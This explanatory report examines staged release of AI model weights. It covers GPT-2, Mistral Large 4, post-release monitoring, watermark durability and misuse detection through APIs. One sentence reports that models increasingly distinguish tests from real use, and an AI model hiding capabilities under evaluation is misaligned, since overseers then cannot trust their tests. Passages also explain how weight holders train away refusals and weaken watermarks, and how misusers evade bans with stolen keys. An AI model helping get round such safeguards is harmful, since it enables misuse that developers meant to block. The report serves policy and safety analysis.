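# Staged release and open model weights: can a closed observation period prevent irreversible misuse?

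## What is staged release, and where did the idea come from?

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available in steps, with a decision at each step on whether to continue. The name dates from 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four instalments over nine months. Since then, some developers and policy researchers have proposed a version for models that will eventually be open to download. The developer first offers the model only through its own servers, watches what people do with it, and then publishes the model itself. Once the model is published, the developer can't recall the copies other people have downloaded, even if someone finds a dangerous use for it. Supporters hope the observation period will reveal such uses while the developer can still withhold the model. Critics doubt that it will, or think its drawbacks are too great.

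### Weights, access and safeguards

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, describes training the model on text from 8 million web pages to predict each next word from the words before it. Training adjusts the weights, of which GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion, until the predictions are good. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

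A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an application programming interface, or API. The user's software sends a request to the servers, which run the model and send back the answer. The developer can log requests, filter them, refuse some of them, close an account, or quickly replace the model with a safer one.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which can add a skill or remove a habit. In a harmless-looking demonstration in 2019, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write new ones for a given star rating and product category. Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API, where they can set limits on it, but anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them on anything.

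This is why it matters where a safeguard sits. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, chiefly the refusal of dangerous requests. They run others around the model, such as input and output filters, account monitoring, and bans. The published file does not include this second group. In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) warned that developers who publish weights may be unable to rely on such safeguards, because a malicious user who has the weights can often remove them. The file does include the trained refusals, but a user may be able to remove those with further training.

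An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model, in the stricter use of the term, also comes with the other things used to make it, such as the training data and code, though people often call any downloadable model "open source". The difference matters a lot to a researcher who wants to rebuild a model or understand why it behaves as it does, but little to someone who wants to misuse it, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

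### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and opening it fully. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged release options in six levels, based on models that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. She had been the first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and had since moved to Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many of the world's downloadable models.

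| Level of access | What people outside the developer get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that grows over a planned period | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or chat interface | Midjourney |
| API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
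| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Further down the table, outsiders can examine the model more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over misuse. Levels higher up give more power to the few companies rich enough to build such systems, which Solaiman considers a separate danger. She also notes that a developer can restrict any of the middle levels to chosen people. Restricting downloads makes the model harder to get but can't fully contain it, because an approved user can send the file to somebody else.

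Staged release is the odd row in the table because it describes a move from one level of access to another, whereas a model can stay at hosted or API access for years. GPT-2 is in the staged row because of how it was released, but as Solaiman herself notes, it belongs with the downloadable models if judged by what people can do with it today. The term "staged release" therefore doesn't specify the final level of access, and people have used it for releases that end at quite different levels.

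### One name for three practices

In 2019, OpenAI published the smaller GPT-2 models first. Each model was a separate file, and each publication could not be undone. The process was cautious because the early models were weaker, so a mistake about them would do less harm than a mistake about the largest.

A developer that never means to publish its weights can also widen access in steps, from a few testers to selected customers to everyone. Anthropic's limited release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was an example. The developer can reverse every step, because if testers discover a problem, it can change the model on its own servers or cut off access.

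The kind of staged release examined here starts with a reversible closed period, in which people can use the model only under the developer's control, and ends with the irreversible step of publishing the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of safety measures for writers of technical standards, gives the clearest definition. It calls the practice the staged release of model weights and lists it separately from the gradual widening of access. In this account, the developer first gives trusted partners or the public access through an API to learn what the model can do and to detect harmful or dangerous features. It may then train the model further for safety. Afterwards it can release the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. In European law, systemic risk means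 risk to such things as public health and security on the scale of a society.

Under this definition, release is conditional, so a developer that has already decided to publish whatever it sees is only delaying release. The definition also allows the model to change during the closed period. That is sensible if testers find faults, but the model people later download may differ slightly from the one they observed. Gipiškis and colleagues do not say how long the closed period should last or what evidence is enough for confidence. Z.ai, the Chinese company that held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026, had to decide both for itself.

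Staged release has become more appealing as laboratory testing has become less dependable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. A closed period seems to offer a way to gather some of that proof before the weights are released. To see whether it has ever worked that way, we can start with the first case, a model that could do very little by current standards.

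### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue almost any opening with a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with abuse or fakery, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size. The company called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit who might do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

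In May, OpenAI released a model with 355 million parameters and a large collection of sample texts from all four sizes, so that researchers could study the output of models they could not yet download. (OpenAI's early posts list the same first two models at 117 and 345 million parameters.) OpenAI defined staged release in its May update as the gradual release of a family of models over time, meant to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next. The model with 774 million parameters came out in August. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the last stage, the release of the full model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

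Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of how OpenAI used the time between stages in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which the company published with the August stage and updated for the last. They divided possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats", which are well-funded groups such as those that work for states. To watch the lower two tiers, they followed websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, on the theory that public talk is an early sign of private development.

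Solaiman and colleagues found that some people had discussed misusing GPT-2 and a few had explicit plans, but nobody seemed to be sharing malicious code, and the people in these discussions showed little understanding of the technology. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the researchers attributed the initial burst to press coverage. They concluded that the threat from less skilled abusers was less immediate than they had thought in February.

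Four outside groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. In the Cornell work that OpenAI cited in August, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's output at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers, who study terrorism and extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed that it could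 then produce propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's texts. But in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy, and had noted that fine-tuning the generator made detection harder.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Solaiman and colleagues report that students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. They conclude that once OpenAI had described the model and released its smaller versions, withholding the largest could not keep a motivated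 group from having one. Other laboratories also published larger language models after August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, explaining in November that it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers thought the February decision was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Within a day of the announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The essay made a case for releasing the model because that side had received little careful thought, but it did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it. The debate continued after the final stage, and so did interest in staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks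 of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report from Stanford University, described the GPT-2 delay as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

### What nine quiet months proved

OpenAI wrote five years later that it released the full weights after it "did not observe significant misuse effects". This is a fair description of how the company decided, but it is weak evidence that watching first makes publication safe.

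GPT-2 was a poor tool for the crimes on OpenAI's list. OpenAI estimated that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and the model did worse on technical subjects. It repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it still had difficulty producing convincing template messages without close human supervision. A spammer in 2019 had cheaper ways to write spam. We would expect little misuse of a model this weak whether or not publishing language models openly is dangerous in general, so the absence of misuse doesn't show whether it is. OpenAI seems to have understood this, since it predicted in its November post that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent.

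OpenAI also had a poor view of what people were doing with the models. It had published the smaller ones as files, so people who downloaded them left no record of their requests on its servers. It could still look at public conversation, where amateurs might reveal misuse but a government agency or a careful criminal gang almost certainly would not. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their finding does not rule out misuse by skilled groups, which are difficult to observe and which OpenAI could not spare significant resources to track. They add that several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2. A closed period behind an API would at least have produced logs, which is the main reason to be careful about treating GPT-2 as a precedent for such a period.

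It is also unclear what would have made OpenAI stop. In May it listed the factors it weighed, including ease of use, the likelihood of replication, evidence of use in the wild, and demand from legitimate users, but it gave no thresholds. In the August post announcing the release of the next model, OpenAI said the Cornell results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It also went ahead with publication although the Middlebury team had shown that extremists could adapt the model. None of this was unreasonable, given that others could build the model anyway, but nobody learned whether a bad finding would have led OpenAI to withhold the weights.

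The nine months helped others prepare. Outsiders could study sample texts and a working detector before or along with the largest model, the Cornell surveys gave a rough idea of how persuasiveness grew with model size, and others could copy the legal agreement that OpenAI drafted for its partners. This preparation would matter more with a stronger model. A closed period is supposed to provide a different benefit, which is catching a danger in time to withhold the weights.

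### From smaller models to closed periods

In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, the far more capable GPT-3, through an API and did not publish the weights. It later gave two reasons. Selling access paid for research, and OpenAI could restrict API access if an application turned out to be harmful, which it could not do with published weights. After that, "staged release" at the large American laboratories came to mean gradually widening access to a model whose weights stay private.

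People writing about audits kept the idea of observing a model before its full release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that independent auditors examine a model during a staged release. It warned that if the developer chose the auditors, they might fear losing their early access for sharing unflattering results, so it proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access. Such a board would also bring a wider range of uses to light, though the paper acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal all of them.

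In 2022, the company Stability AI made an early attempt at a closed period before publication. It offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after twelve days. She estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so twelve days was much too short. A closed period lasts only as long as the developer can keep the weights secure, which becomes harder with every partner who receives a copy for testing.

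A developer may also hold weights back for reasons other than safety. It may want to earn money from API customers while nobody else can host the model, or it may not have finished training. These motives are hard to separate in the recent case of the French company Mistral AI. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, through its API and announced that the weights would follow on 27 October, as Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reported. The stated reason for the gap was that security tests had to be completed first, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* names the testers as cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* adds that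 security experts and authorities would try a version with fewer safety restrictions, which is a sensible precaution because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train away the model's refusals.

But the preview was also a product that Mistral billed by use, and Mistral was still training the model. It told customers to expect large improvements in the following weeks, and Clubic pointed out that the preview was therefore not quite the final version. What testers learned from it applied to the published weights only to the extent that the last weeks of training had changed nothing important.

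The weights appeared on 29 October, two days after the announced date, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The licence allows anyone to train the model further and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service must buy a separate licence from Mistral. This restriction makes the model open-weight rather than open-source. It also counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation for the delay, since Mistral kept control over commercial hosting after publication and gained only about three weeks of extra exclusivity by waiting. The fixed date is harder to reconcile with the definition by Gipiškis and colleagues, in which publication depends on what the developer finds. Mistral could have postponed publication over a bad result, but it had promised the weights to its customers before the tests were complete.

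## Why can a release of weights not be undone, and what can still be monitored afterwards?

If somebody had found a serious danger in Mistral Large 4 the day after its weights were released, Mistral could have deleted only its own copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, so this concern is not limited to companies that keep their weights private.

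### What people do with the file

The first copies of the weights usually come from the developer's page on a site such as Hugging Face. Some people then upload them elsewhere, and the developer has no control over these mirrors. Others quantize the weights, which means storing each one with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half a terabyte at 4 bits.

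Many users then change the model. They may fine-tune it, merge it with another by combining the two sets of weights, or train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) sorted the links between models on Hugging Face and found that 50 percent were fine-tunes, 33 percent adapters, 10 percent quantized copies and 4 percent merges. People who have never had contact with the original developer can then make further derivatives from any of these.

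This limits what a developer can learn from a closed period, which covers only one version of the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, points out that a model may pass a safety evaluation that some of its derivatives would fail. Nobody has to evaluate those derivatives before people use them.

Some copies never appear in public. A hospital may run a model on its own machines to protect patient data, and a criminal may run one on a rented server to avoid attention. The developer's download counter shows at most that somebody downloaded a file.

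### What becomes of each control

Publication affects a developer's controls in different ways. Some disappear entirely, while others continue to work on people who cooperate.

| Control | While the model is available only through the API | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The developer can record all requests and answers | It sees only requests to its own service |
| Filtering | It can block dangerous requests and answers | Anyone who runs a copy can leave the filter out |
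| Banning | It can close an abuser's account | The abuser can run a copy instead |
| Patching | It can replace a faulty model for everyone at once | It can offer a new version, which users may ignore |
| Rolling back | It can restore an older version if an update goes wrong | It can recommend the older version, but the newer one stays in circulation |
| Withdrawing | It can shut the model down | It can delete its own page, but other people's copies remain |

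Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, goes a little further and argues that no such intervention exists once the weights are public. That is true for people who want to misuse the model, but most users don't. If a developer publishes a corrected version and explains what was wrong with the old one, a bank that runs the model will probably install it. But as Tse and colleagues note, the correction works only if users choose to adopt it, and an attacker who profits from the fault has good reason to keep the old file.

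The same difference appears in fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that a developer can detect when a customer uses its own service to train away a model's refusals, and can revoke access, but can do neither with a downloaded copy. A developer may fail to detect abuse on its service, but if it finds the abuse late, it can still stop it. Anthropic was able to suspend Claude Fable 5 in 2026 only because it still held the weights.

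### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway, which had helped to develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Runway tried to withdraw the model in late August 2024 by deleting it from the site, along with the company's other models there.

Runway did not publicly explain the decision in detail. A likely reason is a December 2023 report from the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training data. The Stanford researchers recommended ending distribution, where feasible, of models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safety measures. But Runway did not delete the model until eight months after the report, and it did not confirm the connection.

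The model had been public for almost two years when Runway withdrew it. Volunteers put a mirror on Hugging Face itself, under nearly the same name, and the many derivatives stayed where they were. For most users, the main effect of the withdrawal was that programs that fetched the model from Runway's old address stopped working until someone pointed them to the mirror.

The case is limited evidence because the publisher removed the model, while Hugging Face left the mirror up. If every large hosting site had tried hard to remove the model, it would have been harder to find, but the copies on people's own computers would have remained.

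### How much monitoring is possible at all

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The report reviews 87 papers and draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which cover whether a system still works, stays in service, serves its human users well, resists attack and misuse, complies with the rules, and has good effects on a large scale.

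The experts described a field without agreed methods for monitoring. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one of them said. Developers, hosts and companies that build applications each see only part of how a model is used. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the company serving them monitors use and shares what it finds, and privacy law or promises to customers may prevent that. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each has its own criteria, and workshop participants thought incident monitoring depended heavily on what reached the news.

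These are expert opinions and excerpts from the literature rather than measurements, and most concern AI systems in general. They suggest that a developer sees less through its own API than the table above might imply. That doesn't reduce the visibility lost by publishing the weights, because the developer then has to rely even more on other people to notice and report harm.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), it instead encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Researchers have nevertheless developed several ways to monitor some of what happens after release.

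### Watermarks in what a model writes

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that readers don't notice but a detector can find. In one common scheme for text, a secret key and the preceding tokens (words or parts of words) determine a "green list" at every step, a random-looking fraction γ of the vocabulary. The software adds a small bonus δ to the score of every green token before the model chooses the next token. If γ is one quarter, 200 tokens of ordinary text should include about 50 green ones, give or take about 6. A text of that length with 80 green tokens almost certainly carries the watermark.

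Someone who downloads a model controls the software that chooses the tokens and can leave out the bonus. Researchers have therefore tried to build the bias into the weights. One way is distillation, which trains a model to imitate watermarked output. Another, called GaussMark, adds a secret pattern of small random changes to some of the weights. Its detector tests whether changes that follow this pattern make a given text more likely.

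In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether such watermarks last. They watermarked a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and altered it in ways common on Hugging Face. They had each altered model continue the openings of 100 news texts, then counted how often the detector found the watermark in the results. They set the detector to raise a false alarm on 5 percent of unmarked texts.

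| What the researchers did to the watermarked model | Distilled watermark detected | GaussMark detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Set half of the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merged it equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned all weights on web text for 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned all weights on web text for 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

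The watermarks survived compression, probably because compression methods are designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible. They mostly did not survive fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning in these tests was ordinary training on web text, not an attempt to remove them. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less damage to the watermarks in general writing, but they faded quickly in mathematical text.

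Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. They averaged the model with its unmarked original at each training step and trained the watermark to survive the averaging. With one popular merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by 51 at best. Fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98 percent to 15–25 percent on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40 percent on other subjects.

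*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) places the watermark in the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token. The detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. It recognised at least 99 percent of marked texts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. The paper also reports that fine-tuning erases this watermark less easily than earlier ones. *MarkTune* (2025), a refinement of GaussMark, also claims strong resistance to changes in the weights. These results come from the inventors' own tests, and someone who knows the method and has time may still be able to defeat either watermark.

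OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the unmarked last layer secret, because anyone with both versions of the layer could subtract one from the other and find the watermark. The method therefore can't help with models whose original weights are already public. A developer would have to add the watermark before publication, and preferably before the closed period begins.

Even a watermark that nobody could remove would help only with misuse whose output reaches someone who checks for it. A social network could scan large numbers of posts for one. But if someone uses a model at home to plan an attack, the conversation never passes through a detector. Anyone who wants to avoid watermarks can also choose one of the many open models without them.

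### Fingerprints of the model itself

Investigators sometimes want to know which model somebody is running, rather than who or what wrote a text. The traces that identify a model are called fingerprints. If investigators have the model's weights, they can compare them with those of known models. More often the model runs behind an online service, and they can only send it requests and study the answers.

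*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two ways someone might misrepresent the origin of a model. A company might fine-tune an open image generator, sell access in breach of the licence and claim the model as its own. Or someone might train the generator on illegal material while claiming to offer the unmodified original. Fine-tuning can remove the traces in the images that would reveal the base model, so an auditor has to distinguish adapted versions of that model from an unknown range of other models.

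A successful identification could support a licence claim or a prosecution. But the auditor has to know that the service exists and be able to query it, so private use cannot be identified this way.

### Following a model through its derivatives

Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model they started from and which licence applies. Researchers can use these entries to draw a family tree of published models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, used such a tree to find out how long restrictions on use remain visible as people modify and republish a model. A restriction might forbid using the model for surveillance or to write malware.

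Xu and colleagues collected data on all 2,142,823 public model repositories on the site in October 2025. They reconstructed 1,033,781 links between a model and a derivative from the models' metadata, descriptions and names. A program then searched the licences for restrictions linked to harmful uses. In a check on 200 licences, 96 percent of those the program flagged did contain such restrictions, and the program found 91 percent of the licences that contained them. The researchers started from 1,916 original models with restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps.

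The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. Starting from 100 percent, that rate would leave about 59 percent after one step, 20 percent after three and 7 percent after five. Xu and colleagues also found that only 38 percent of direct derivatives had a public record good enough to judge which restrictions applied. That share rose above half at times between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26 percent at the sixth and 9 percent at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", because beyond it at least 80 percent of models lack enough evidence for a judgement.

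The collapse happens because fine-tuning carries a model's abilities into the new file but not its licence, which each uploader has to state again. In Python packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form, Xu and colleagues found that the average strictness of licences fell to 0.53 of its starting value after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that openness alone doesn't cause the collapse.

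*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that in some model families, including Google's Gemma, half of the direct derivatives lost their licence information. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced paths from training data through models to applications. Of the 87,639 paths with a known licence at every stage, 32,901 dropped at least one category of licence along the way.

These studies measure record-keeping, not misuse. Xu and colleagues point out that a restriction can still be legally binding after it disappears from a web page. A criminal would ignore it even if it were still there. Missing records mainly affect honest developers, who can't follow a rule they never see, and investigators trying to trace a model's origin. The tree also includes only models that somebody chose to publish.

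Many popular models are released without such restrictions. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4 percent of the 500 leading open models have permissive open-source software licences, which can't forbid particular fields of use. Another 17.8 percent have custom licences with rules on use, and 3.4 percent are Gemma models under a separate policy.

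### What hosts and API logs can add

A hosting site can delete a dangerous model, make people identify themselves before a download, or require better records. Xu and colleagues simulated two rules for better records. Under the first, models with missing information inherited the restrictions of their ancestors. This did not move the horizon when the site enforced it on fewer than half of those models, because many families had no stated terms for a derivative to inherit. The second rule, which required every model to declare its terms and made restrictions the default, worked better. It moved the horizon from 7 steps to an average of 7.3 when the site enforced it on a quarter of the models, and to 19.8 when the site enforced it on three quarters.

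This would be useful for tracing honest reuse. But someone who wants to hide a derivative can present it as a new model, upload it to a less strict site or send it privately. The simulation covers missing information but does not test this kind of evasion.

The developer may also keep offering the published model through its own API, where it still has logs. These logs, and abuse reports from other companies with comparable closed models, could reveal kinds of abuse that probably also occur on private copies. But people planning deliberate misuse have good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs, so the logs are likely to understate such misuse by an unknown amount. Rao and colleagues cite a related warning from the researchers behind Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, that patterns found with Clio may not hold for systems with different capabilities and users.

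### Does the irreversibility matter in practice?

Published weights cannot be recalled, but the largest models need expensive hardware, which limits who can misuse them. Half a terabyte of compressed weights far exceeds the memory of a home computer, and fine-tuning usually needs more memory than running the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, since few others can afford to run and modify them.

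The need for special hardware limits who can misuse a model at first, but it offers less protection later. One capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the result, or sell access to it online so that customers don't need the hardware themselves. Computers that can run the released model also get cheaper over time.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for intervening at the hardware level, because weights spread like encryption software, whereas governments can verify and control physical equipment, as they do with uranium centrifuges. It argues against relying on closed weights, since closing access to models on its own moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern, but it acknowledges that a released file can't be recalled. The hardware controls bring risks of their own, so the paper also recommends independent audits and expiry dates to prevent governments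 from using them for censorship.

Age weakens the claim more. GPT-2 is still available to everyone, but hardly anyone worries about it because spammers now have far better free tools. For many kinds of misuse, an old model adds almost nothing to what people can already do. Its irreversible release then no longer matters, though often because someone has published a more capable model.

But some dangers last longer than others. Defenders can repair the software flaws that an old model can exploit, but if a model can give real help with making a dangerous pathogen, that help may be just as useful ten years later. A developer therefore can't count on obsolescence to reduce the danger of every capability.

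Hosts can also make a model inconvenient to get, which matters for people who would misuse it on impulse or who don't know where else to look. This helps most in the first hours, before many mirrors exist, and with very large files, which are costly to store and slow to copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was withdrawn after two years, much too late to limit early copying.

Keeping a model closed still leaves some irreversible risk. Thieves or careless partners can leak its weights, as happened with the first version of Stable Diffusion after twelve days. The developer also can't take back answers its API has given, and people can collect them to train their own models. However, the developer can reduce the risk of theft with better security, and a thief may prefer to keep a stolen model secret. Publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, and the developer is certain to lose control of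 them.

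## What can a developer learn by watching how a closed model is used?

During a closed period, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can see what people ask for, how they try to get around its safeguards, and what harms arise that nobody expected. But it can't tell how many misusers it has missed, which is what it would most like to know before publishing the weights.

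### Requests, accounts and tips

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, which are smaller models that score requests and answers for signs of danger. A classifier can block a request immediately or flag it for an investigator, who looks at the rest of the account's activity and at other accounts with similar email addresses, network connections or habits. If the developer offers fine-tuning on its servers, it can also read the examples that customers upload and test the resulting models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's investigators, also lists public information and partners who share intelligence as outside sources of cases.

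Investigators need to look at many requests together because single requests often reveal little. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps claimed that every profile was a real person. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get around European export controls through supplier searches and price enquiries that each looked ordinary.

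A developer also can't see everything that people do with a closed model. Some business customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the developer doesn't store their requests. Anthropic found a platform that used such a service to hide what its users were doing. Criminals also steal API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software reach the model, so that their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. A developer could refuse zero-data-retention agreements during a closed period, but it would then lose customers with confidential data and learn nothing about how they use the model.

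### What monitoring has caught

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 percent of these users had Claude help them develop malware. Only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network), but they were among the most dangerous. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that year to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so their sample can't show how common each kind of misuse is.

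OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The company saw these groups using AI to speed up familiar methods rather than to gain new offensive abilities. But familiar methods can still be dangerous when more people can use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI.

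A single flagged request can expose a network of users. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim that these researchers intended harm. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models from other companies.

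Other cases began with a tip from outside. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account writing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a political campaign in Kenya, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead to a scam network in Cambodia. Public posts can help too. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI linked a group of malware developers to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the group had posted evidence of its work on Telegram. A company that has just trained its first powerful model may have few such contacts and no experienced investigators. If so, it would probably catch a smaller share of misusers than Anthropic or OpenAI.

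Anthropic gives durations for some cases but no typical time to detection. Extortionists linked to the group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks. A lone activist used stolen keys to attack European political parties and related organisations for a month, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that published nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, which suggests the agency's operation lasted at least eleven weeks.

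These are only the operations that Anthropic eventually found, and those it missed may have lasted longer. A closed period of a few weeks could therefore end before the developer notices misuse that began on the first day.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a developer offers a model to N users and its monitoring finds no misuse. Let p be the share of users who misuse the model and s the chance that monitoring catches any one of them. The chance that a randomly chosen user misuses the model and gets caught is sp, so the chance that monitoring catches none of the N users is (1 − sp)^N, or about e^(−spN) when sp is small.

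We can now ask how large p could be before a clean record becomes very unlikely. The usual convention is to stop at a 5 percent chance. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when spN = 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of misuse is

p ≤ 3/(sN).

With s = 1, this is the "rule of three" from medical statistics. If none of n patients has had a certain complication, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this rule and warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

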